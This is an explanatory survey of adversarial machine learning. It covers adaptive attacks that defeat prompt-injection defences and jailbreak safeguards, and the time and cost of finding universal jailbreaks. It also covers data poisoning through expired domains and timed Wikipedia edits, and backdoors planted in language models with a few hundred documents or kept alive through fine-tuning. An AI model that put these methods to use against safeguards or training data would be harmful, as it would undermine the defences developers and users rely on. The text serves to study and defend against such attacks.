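- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON concludes that hidden instructions caused it.

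Nasr and colleagues ran four attacks that all follow the same cycle. The attacker proposes prompts, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The first attack used gradients, and the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third used a search program that had a language model vary the most successful prompts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

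For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate they report:

| Defence | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
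| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 95% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing static with adaptive attacks on the same defence is more informative. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks in the same benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adaptive search.

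These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on varied old attacks will resist new ones. The prompting defences seem to have blocked particular prompts but no general method of attack. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

Many successful prompt injections looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many harmless messages. More training examples may not help much, because the same sentence can be a genuine instruction in one email and an attack in another. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, since they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

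On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans because it counts a success if any one of several hundred people found an attack, so it does not show that a typical participant would have beaten the search.

These attackers may have had more help than most real ones. The search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken, not measure how much effort that takes. But keeping a defence secret gave only limited protection. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

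### Defences tested in November 2026

Newer defences have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker places a pop-up on a page to make the agent sign in to a fake site, grant a permission or download a file. The attacker knows how the defence works but can't see its weights, and can revise each pop-up up to ten times using feedback from the defended agent.

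The researchers tested ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and other elements. The adaptive attacks achieved their final goal about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent. Successful attacks also worked on other agents without further changes.

Lack of training is only part of the explanation. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and their dangerous links were in the page's code, while the defence inspected only the screenshot. Training it on more screenshots would not reveal where the links lead, so it would need a way to check them.

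Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, examined why static tests give such optimistic results. They protected two small language models with defences that need no training. The strongest, a layered defence, marks the user's message as untrusted, reminds the model of its safety rules and then has the model check its own answer in a new context.

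They first tried one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. They then let another language model make up to ten attempts at each request, revising its prompt after every failure. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two protected models:

| Defence | Success with one fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
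| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defence reduced attack success by 71% compared with no defence in the fixed test, but by only 39% against the attacker with ten attempts. It was still the best of the four defences, although the share of harmless requests that Qwen refused rose from 9.6% to 19.6%. On the other model, the fixed test ranked two of the defences in the wrong order.

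Much of the difference comes from repetition. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The actual figure was 45%, probably because some requests are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those keep failing. Even with a 1% success rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

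Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests to separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning from the model's replies. This time the attacker couldn't see the replies and knew only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 70 requests without a defence and 41 with the layered defence. Hiding a chatbot's replies would therefore have helped little here, and limiting the number of attempts would probably have helped more.

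An earlier version of the layered defence also relied on a classifier to determine which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A defence that acts only on prompts flagged as dangerous will miss unfamiliar harmful prompts, however well its other parts work.

### A malware detector trained against two attacks

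Language-model defences are tested against such varied attacks that it is hard to tell how far any learned resistance extends. Li and colleagues' malware experiment gives a clearer answer because they trained the same detector against two specific attacks and then tried each attack on every version.

The detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image. Every month, its operator retrains it on the original labelled data and 500 newly labelled programs. One attack alters the image using projected gradient descent (PGD) and full knowledge of the detector. The other, MalGuise, rewrites a working malicious program without changing what it does, using only the detector's score.

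The researchers then trained versions of the detector on altered examples. The table shows the average attack success rates over five monthly updates, with the share of unaltered malware that each version caught in the last row:

| Test | Ordinary detector | Trained on small PGD changes | Trained on MalGuise programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small PGD changes | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| PGD changes four times as large | 100% | 75.9% | 100% |
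| MalGuise | 12.9% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| Unaltered malware caught | 70.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |

Training on an attack worked well against that same attack. Li and colleagues ran a new search against each trained detector, so the low success rates do not come merely from recognising old examples. For PGD, the test also used four times as many steps as training.

But training a detector on one of these attacks did not protect it against the other. PGD spreads tiny changes across the whole image, while MalGuise changes the program in a few places, so a detector that learns to ignore one pattern of change is unlikely to ignore the other.

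Resistance was limited even within a single type of attack. When the largest allowed PGD change was four times as big, the attack's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training on the larger changes reduced this to 12.1%, but the resulting model caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware. The developer therefore has to predict an attack's strength as well as its type, and preparing for stronger attacks means missing more unaltered malware.

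The PGD results may matter less in practice, because Li and colleagues altered images without building the programs that would produce them. The low MalGuise rates may understate the threat. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions already recognised, which was the malware the detectors classified most confidently. Programs closer to the detection cutoff would probably be easier to disguise.

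Li and colleagues suggest running differently trained detectors together and blocking a program if any of them flags it. An attacker would then have to fool them all with the same program. They have not tested this, and the detectors' false alarms would add up.

### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

Some developers have nevertheless made their models much harder to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The requests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas developers protect most heavily.

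The experts needed ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time taken to break a model measures effort more directly than an attack success rate does, but it is only a rough guide. The comparison covers just two models, and the result depends partly on the testers' skill. Davies (2025) explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the institute broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, but needed a new attack for the later one. The team has also developed more sophisticated attacks as defences have improved, so a team with its earlier skills might have needed even longer to break the later model.

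The improvement does not extend to every kind of request. Davies says one model took about five hours to break for requests involving biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break them for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

More capable models were not much safer by default. In a public competition, differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the progress to companies' work on safeguards, such as safety training and separate monitors that check conversations.

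In its 2026 tests, the institute could still break the best-protected systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's July release, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours. The 2026 requests were about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its rules, the safety monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback from its classifiers. An ordinary attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer.

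An update can stop a known attack completely without removing the general problem, as OpenAI's own testing shows. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one found, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the initial safeguards. After further changes, it solved none with the same jailbreak, but the institute's experts still found other jailbreaks.

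*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with a program FAR.AI built to recombine known jailbreak techniques. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The best developers have therefore learned to block many combinations of known techniques, although the institute's experts could still break GPT-5.6 with better access and their own attacks.

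OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retests it on jailbreaks found in earlier models. The overview doesn't give attack success rates or how long attacks took, so it isn't clear how much harder new jailbreaks are to find.

### The cheapest attack that still works

Higher costs and continued failures are compatible because an attacker needs only one method that works. If he chooses the quickest, the time needed to break a model is:

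time to break the model = the smallest of t₁, t₂, t₃, …

Suppose an expert can copy a public jailbreak in ten minutes, combine known techniques in an hour or invent a new method in seven hours. If the developer blocks the public jailbreak, the expert's fastest attack takes an hour. If the developer also blocks the known combinations, it takes seven hours, 42 times the original figure. A fixed test of only the two blocked methods would show a success rate of zero, although the expert could still succeed in seven hours.

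In this example, the updates did not make the new method harder to invent. The institute's 40-fold increase could have come about the same way. Its experts did not need to invent an attack on the earlier model because a public one worked, so nobody knows how long inventing one would have taken. The later model may well resist new methods better, but the two times alone can't prove it.

The example also shows why some updates achieve little. If an attacker has ten methods that each take an hour, an attack still takes an hour after nine of them are blocked. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke may have had this problem, since the attackers could reword a prompt in so many ways.

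How much an update helps therefore depends on how many similar attacks it blocks along with the one that prompted it. Models often learn to resist attacks that closely resemble past ones. Peng and colleagues' guard stopped most planned variants of the jailbreaks it had learned from. But Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector, which had learned from handwritten jailbreaks, missed most of the successful prompts from two automated attacks. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in malware, where training gave good resistance to a new search of the same kind but none to a different kind.

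Developers cannot easily predict which attacks a model will treat as similar. Training on small PGD changes gave little protection against large ones, even though a person might reasonably group the two together. Developers can better estimate how well a model will resist new attacks by leaving whole types of attack out of the training data and using them only in tests. That estimate covers only types somebody has already thought of, so developers still need people who try to invent new ones.

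A model that is hard to attack today may not stay that way, even if the model itself doesn't change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this could let a computer carry out in minutes an attack that once took an expert hours.

Seven hours of expert work will deter most people who are merely curious, and a novice would probably need far longer. A well-funded group can easily afford that work and may use the result many times, because a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests until the developer finds and blocks it.

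## Whether the attacker or the defender can respond last

When a developer updates a model to block a jailbreak, the fix works until somebody finds a way around it. The side that acts last has an advantage because it can study what the other side has done. Game theory offers a way to calculate the size of that advantage. Which side has it depends on the type of attack and on how often the defender updates the model.

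### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game with costs. The spammer gains something from each spam email that gets through and pays for each change he makes to it. He therefore solves this problem for every email:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: original score − total reduction < cutoff

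The attacker makes the changes only if he would gain more than he loses by making them. To get "free prize" past the toy filter, he has to lower the message's score by more than 3, which he can do by adding the two words "meeting" and "report".

The provider can then work backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, its new filter considers every original spam email x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

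P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam)

Few spammers would naturally write an email containing "free", "prize", "meeting" and "report". But this spammer adds "meeting" and "report" to every "free prize" email, so the new filter treats the combination as a strong sign of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails, and let the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam email. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. Once the filter was adjusted for the attack, it missed 93. It also stopped blocking the two genuine emails it had originally blocked, because a spammer would have disguised emails like those. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam emails before it was adjusted and 164 afterwards.

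Both sides did well when they moved last, but the filter's response relied on assumptions that favored it. The provider knew the spammer's costs and method exactly, and the spammer, who knew everything about the old filter, had designed his disguises for it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called such perfect knowledge of a filter unrealistic and developed efficient ways for an attacker to reverse-engineer a linear filter. A provider has fewer chances than that attacker to learn what it needs, which is the spammer's costs.

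When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game, it never stabilized. As with "meeting" in the toy filter, retraining made the added words useless to the spammer. He stopped using them, and after another round of training the filter no longer associated them with spam.

### What the side that commits first loses

A small example shows the cost of committing first. Suppose a provider can prepare its filter for added words or for replaced words, but not for both. The spammer can use either trick. The table gives the share of spam delivered:

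| | Spammer adds words | Spammer replaces words |
|---|---|---|
| Filter prepared for added words | 10% | 80% |
| Filter prepared for replaced words | 60% | 20% |

If the provider commits to a filter first, the spammer chooses the attack that gets more spam delivered, which is 80% with one filter and 60% with the other. The provider's best choice is therefore the filter that prepares for replaced words, which limits delivery to 60%. If the spammer commits first, the provider can limit him to 10% or 20%, depending on his attack, so he replaces words and gets 20% of his spam delivered. The share of spam delivered is thus 40 percentage points higher when the provider commits first.

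Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, note that responding last is never worse in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In this example, the general rule is:

max over tricks (min over filters of spam delivered) ≤ min over filters (max over tricks of spam delivered)

The left side is 20% and the right side is 60%. They would be equal if the table had a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither the attacker nor the defender would want to change alone. The table has none, so from any cell one of them gains by switching, then the other does, in a cycle much like the one Dalvi and colleagues observed.

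The provider can reduce the loss by choosing between the two filters at random for each message. If it uses the filter for added words 4 times in 11, about 42% of spam gets through whichever trick the spammer uses. This works even if the spammer knows the odds, as long as he can't tell which filter will check a particular message.

Real spam filtering is not quite zero-sum, since a spammer wants sales and gains nothing when the filter blocks somebody's genuine mail. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, allowed for this in a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The provider commits to a filter with weights w, and the email senders then choose the reply that suits them best. The provider anticipates that reply:

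best filter = the w that minimises the provider's cost, given the senders' best reply to w

They trained filters on samples from the oldest 4,000 emails in each of four collections and tested them on later ones, in date order. The collections covered periods from about three months to seven years. Across all comparisons, the most successful leader-follower filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. This filter, which modelled what spammers actually want, also beat a version that assumed senders would do as much damage as possible, by 48 to 9.

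The advantage was small on the shortest collection, where email had little time to change, and it shrank as the training data grew. Each training sample contained only 400 emails, far fewer than a real provider has. As in other tests on archived data, the spammers were not responding to the filters being tested. Even so, the results suggest that a provider that can't update its filter often should plan for how spammers will respond when it builds the filter.

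### How update speed changes the order

Brückner and Scheffer assumed that the provider commits first because a spammer can test a filter before sending anything. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on how often each side changes. If a filter stays unchanged for months, spammers have time to find the best reply to it. But if the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers commit first, because most of the week's spam reaches a filter that has already adapted to it.

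Zrnic and colleagues prove that a side that adapts much faster than the other effectively responds last, if it learns well from what it observes. A provider that waits weeks for correct labels may not get this benefit even if it retrains every hour.

Even with fast updates, the attacker moves last in each evasion attack, because the filter is already in place when he writes the message. An update an hour later helps only with the rest of the campaign and can't undo the harm if somebody has already opened the message and paid. Moving last is also why Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers had such an advantage over published defences.

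People can also manipulate a model that adapts quickly by anticipating its response. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who sometimes switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. This worked because the algorithm reacted quickly and predictably, which also lets an attacker plant false drift.

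Committing first can sometimes be an advantage. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which people alter their data to get a higher score from a linear regression. If each person can shift their data by up to two units, having the people commit first instead of the model reduces the error due to manipulation from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises the people's gain from 0.40 to 0.50. They alter their data less because they expect the model to discount heavily altered data. The example fits loan applicants better than spammers, whose interests conflict more directly with the provider's.

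### Photographs altered against face recognition

With data poisoning, the order of moves can favour the party that trains the model. The clearest case is face recognition, where some companies collect photographs from the web to build systems that can identify strangers. Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that slightly alter a person's photographs before they go online, so that a system trained on them will later fail to recognise that person. In security research, the person protecting their privacy is called the attacker and the company the defender.

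Face-recognition systems typically use a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. To identify a new photograph, they find the labelled picture with the most similar numbers. Fawkes and LowKey alter a person's labelled pictures so that the network gives them misleading numbers. An unaltered security-camera photograph of that person will then match somebody else. Users can't see the company's network, so the tools calculate the changes using known networks and rely on those changes also working on the company's.

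Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, distinguish two versions of this contest. The static game has one round:

1. The user posts pictures with changes too small for people to notice.
2. The company trains a model on those pictures.
3. The model tries to identify the user in an unaltered photograph.
4. The user wins if it gets the identity wrong.

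Poisoning can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered the training pictures of selected people and reduced a model's accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%.

The dynamic game has many rounds. The user posts new pictures in each, and both sides can change their methods. But the company keeps all the earlier pictures, and the user can't alter a picture after the company has copied it. The condition for lasting protection is therefore much stricter:

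a picture posted in round j must defeat every training method the company can use in rounds j, j + 1, j + 2, …

The company needs only one method that works on the old pictures. It can then ignore newer ones, because a person's face changes slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise that person at 30.

They tested the tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they used a tool to alter 70% of one celebrity's pictures, which represented all the pictures of that person the company would collect. The system then tried to identify the person in the unaltered 30%. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

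The company's simplest response was to use the tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on pictures of 265 of the celebrities and trained a network called WebFace on both the original and the altered versions. It learned to give similar numbers to both versions, even for people who were not among the 265. The company only needed to be able to run the tools, without knowing how they worked.

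| Pictures the person posted | Company's network | Error rate for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | WebFace | 8% |
| Altered with Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77% |
| Altered with Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace, trained on altered pictures | No higher than for the average person |
| Altered with Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 100% |
| Half altered with Fawkes 0.3, half with 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| Altered with LowKey | CLIP, adapted to faces | 16% |

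This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the changes to the pictures were already set. The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered pictures, with almost no false alarms. The company could use it to discard altered pictures of a person if it also had unaltered ones.

### Waiting for newer models

A company may defeat these tools just by upgrading its model, even if it has never heard of them. Fawkes 0.3, released in July 2020, worked well only against WebFace, the network its developers had designed it to fool. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, fooled several other networks but failed against the newer MagFace and against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. LowKey still worked against MagFace. Against the adapted CLIP, it raised the error rate from about 8% for unaltered pictures to 16%.

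Upgrading Fawkes did not restore protection to people who had used the old version. When each version had altered half of a person's pictures, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 had altered all of them. The weakly protected half was enough for the company to recognize the person. A single unaltered picture could also greatly reduce a person's protection, and most people already have unaltered pictures online.

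These face tests are weaker evidence about the effect of time than they first appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the tools failed partly because they weren't designed against those networks. A separate test on ordinary pictures covered a longer period. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered images to fool four classifiers that were current in 2015, which reduced the share of images with the right answer among the classifiers' top five guesses from 93% to zero. On the same images, a classifier from December 2015 scored 36%, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Progress between those dates was uneven, but the alterations clearly became less effective.

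The face tests also involved only one protected person at a time and used pictures the researchers had already cropped and aligned, which may make the company's task easier than it would be in practice. A tool that made secret changes that differed for each person might stop the company from learning to resist them, but the changes would still have to work against later networks.

A company that never retrains or replaces its network gives up this advantage. If it had kept the original WebFace, it would have continued to misidentify most people who used the tools, no matter how long it waited. A company can benefit from updating its network without newer photographs, and may be better off with older ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that it could use only pictures posted before the first tools appeared.

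Updating a model and updating its training data are separate decisions. A face recognition company can apply a better training method to its old data because faces change slowly. A spam filter provider can do the same with saved mail, but it also needs new examples, which may be poisoned. Nor can it undo the effects of messages that a poisoned filter has already delivered or blocked. For both, responding last means training a new model from the data. Further training of the old model may or may not remove the poison.

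### Tools that protect artists' work

Artists who publish online are in much the same position as Fawkes users. Two tools for them, Glaze (2023) and Nightshade (2024), come from the University of Chicago group that made Fawkes. Glaze alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns a style different from the artist's. Nightshade aims to damage the generator itself, for example by altering pictures of dogs so that the generator draws something else when a user asks for a dog. With both tools, the artist has to choose the alteration before publishing, and anyone who copies the file can then spend years looking for a way around it.

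Researchers soon found ways around both tools. In 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr showed that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, was enough to defeat Glaze and similar protections. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which learns from examples made with the public tools to detect and remove the alterations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used a very similar method against Fawkes.

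Newer protections for photographs have some of the same weaknesses. *DP^2-VL* (2026) alters private photographs to stop models that handle both images and text from learning about the people in them. The alterations shift the pictures away from their usual place in the model's internal representation. Blurring or compressing the pictures partly reversed this shift, and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator, reversed more of it. The shift is only an indirect measure of protection, so these results don't show how much a model could learn from the cleaned pictures.

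Detection alone is less of a problem for artists than for people avoiding face recognition. If a developer finds and discards the altered pictures, artists who wanted to keep their work out of the training data have succeeded. Glaze and Nightshade can be useful as long as removing the alterations takes more work than skipping the picture, but a picture published today may not stay protected.

### Buying expired web addresses

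The attacker can respond last if they can change the data after the trainer has decided to trust it. Many large image collections are too big to distribute, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their publishers release only each image's web address and caption. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this delay.

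Website owners rent their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the name. A buyer can then put a different image at each address on the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user get different content from the same address. Older collections generally had more images at expired domains:

| Collection | Released | Share of images at expired domains |
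|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% |

COYO-700M is an exception to the trend. Its publishers took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day of its release an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year, but may need far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, at addresses they could have bought for $1,000. They left the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter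 flag a harmless picture as unsuitable, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded the requests, without supplying any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads of the collections that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already attacked CC-3M or LAION-400M this way, and found none.

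The main fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. The publisher stores the hash h of each original image, and the downloader keeps a new copy x′ only if:

H(x′) = h

Publishing hashes with a dataset lets downloaders reject any file that an attacker changed after publication, so the attacker can no longer respond last. Six of the datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. But three large datasets published after they first described the attack still had no hashes.

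Hashes also reject harmless changes. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized or re-saved most of the others. A looser comparison would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it. Someone who saved a full copy when the collection first appeared avoids both problems.

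### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker may need to control a page for only a few minutes. Many developers train language models on Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles on a fixed schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site quickly, but a malicious edit that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy. An attacker can therefore make the edit just before the article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

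When they studied the English Wikipedia, it made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, at a similar speed each time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

expected time ≈ start of this copy + (time of the article's last copy − start of that copy)

If the last copy reached an article nine hours after copying began, the next one probably will too. Predictions made this way were usually right to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier times as well, an attacker could make an edit within about an hour of when the article is copied. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had lasted longer than that.

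From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%, partly because smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on suspicious users would probably keep a real attacker well below these shares. An attacker who cared about only a few articles would need to poison far less than 6.5%.

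Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which would make it harder for an attacker to guess when a given article will be copied. Doing this over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from an edit that volunteers remove after two and a half hours, which is how long they took on average.

Wikipedia could also let its moderators respond last by holding each copy for a day and applying their corrections before releasing it. Volunteers reversed about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number left in the copy to about a fifth. Neither change would stop an edit that looks correct to human readers. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia has adopted either change, though they proposed both to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the weakness.

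## Whether further training removes poison already in a model

Training a large language model from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers often update an existing model by training it further. If an attacker poisoned the earlier training data, the update may weaken the resulting backdoor, leave it unchanged or occasionally strengthen it.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

The toy spam filter shows the basic problem. The spammer's newsletters gave the string "zx41" a weight of -6, enough to get a "free prize" message delivered. Suppose the provider keeps the old weights and corrects them slightly after each new message:

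change in a word's weight = learning rate × (correct answer − predicted probability of spam) × (1 if the message contains the word, 0 if not)

The correct answer is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail, and the learning rate scales each correction. If no new message contains "zx41", the last factor is always 0 for that string, so its weight stays at -6 however long the provider trains.

The outcome depends on which weights the provider starts from and which mail it uses:

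| What the provider does | Weight of "zx41" | "Free prize" with "zx41" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the filter unchanged | -6 | -1, delivered |
| Trains the old weights further on clean mail | -6 | About -1, delivered |
| Trains a new filter on the old mail | -6 | -1, delivered |
| Trains a new filter without the newsletters | 0 | 5, blocked |

A backdoored spam filter that is never updated keeps its backdoor and may also miss newer kinds of spam. If an update leaves the backdoor in place, the filter can still catch current ordinary spam, which gives the provider less reason to suspect it.

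A neural network has no separate weight for each trigger. The same weights handle many kinds of input, so training on clean data can damage a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation for one small training step:

backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (B · G)

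The backdoor loss is low when the model is very likely to carry out the hidden behaviour if its input contains the trigger. B is the gradient of that loss, G is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η is the learning rate. B · G is the sum, over all the model's weights, of B's value for each weight times G's value for the same weight.

Suppose a network has two weights, B is (3, 4) and η is 0.01. If G is (−2, 1), then B · G is −6 + 4 = −2, so the clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.02 and weakens the backdoor. If G is (2, −1), the step lowers the loss by 0.02 and strengthens the backdoor. If G is (4, −3), B · G is 0 and the backdoor stays unchanged, like the weight of "zx41".

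Zhan and colleagues use the formula to define two properties of a poisoned model:

strength = −log(backdoor loss before training + a tiny constant)

compatibility = (B · G) ÷ length of B

A strong backdoor can lose more of its effect before it stops working. When compatibility is positive, clean training at first reinforces the backdoor. In the example, B has a length of 5, so the compatibility is −0.4, 0.4 or 0.

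The researchers tested both properties on versions of a coding model with 7 billion parameters. Among versions with nearly the same compatibility, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest worked up to 95% of the time. Among versions of similar strength, backdoors generally survived better when compatibility was higher. But the formula covers only one training step, and both gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict how a long training run will end.

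### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a language model, uses text mostly from the web, where attackers can alter pages. Researchers long did not know whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of this text or only a certain number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

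The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each size, the standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models were trained on much more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for every combination.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

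With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. The extra clean text in the large models' training data did not weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

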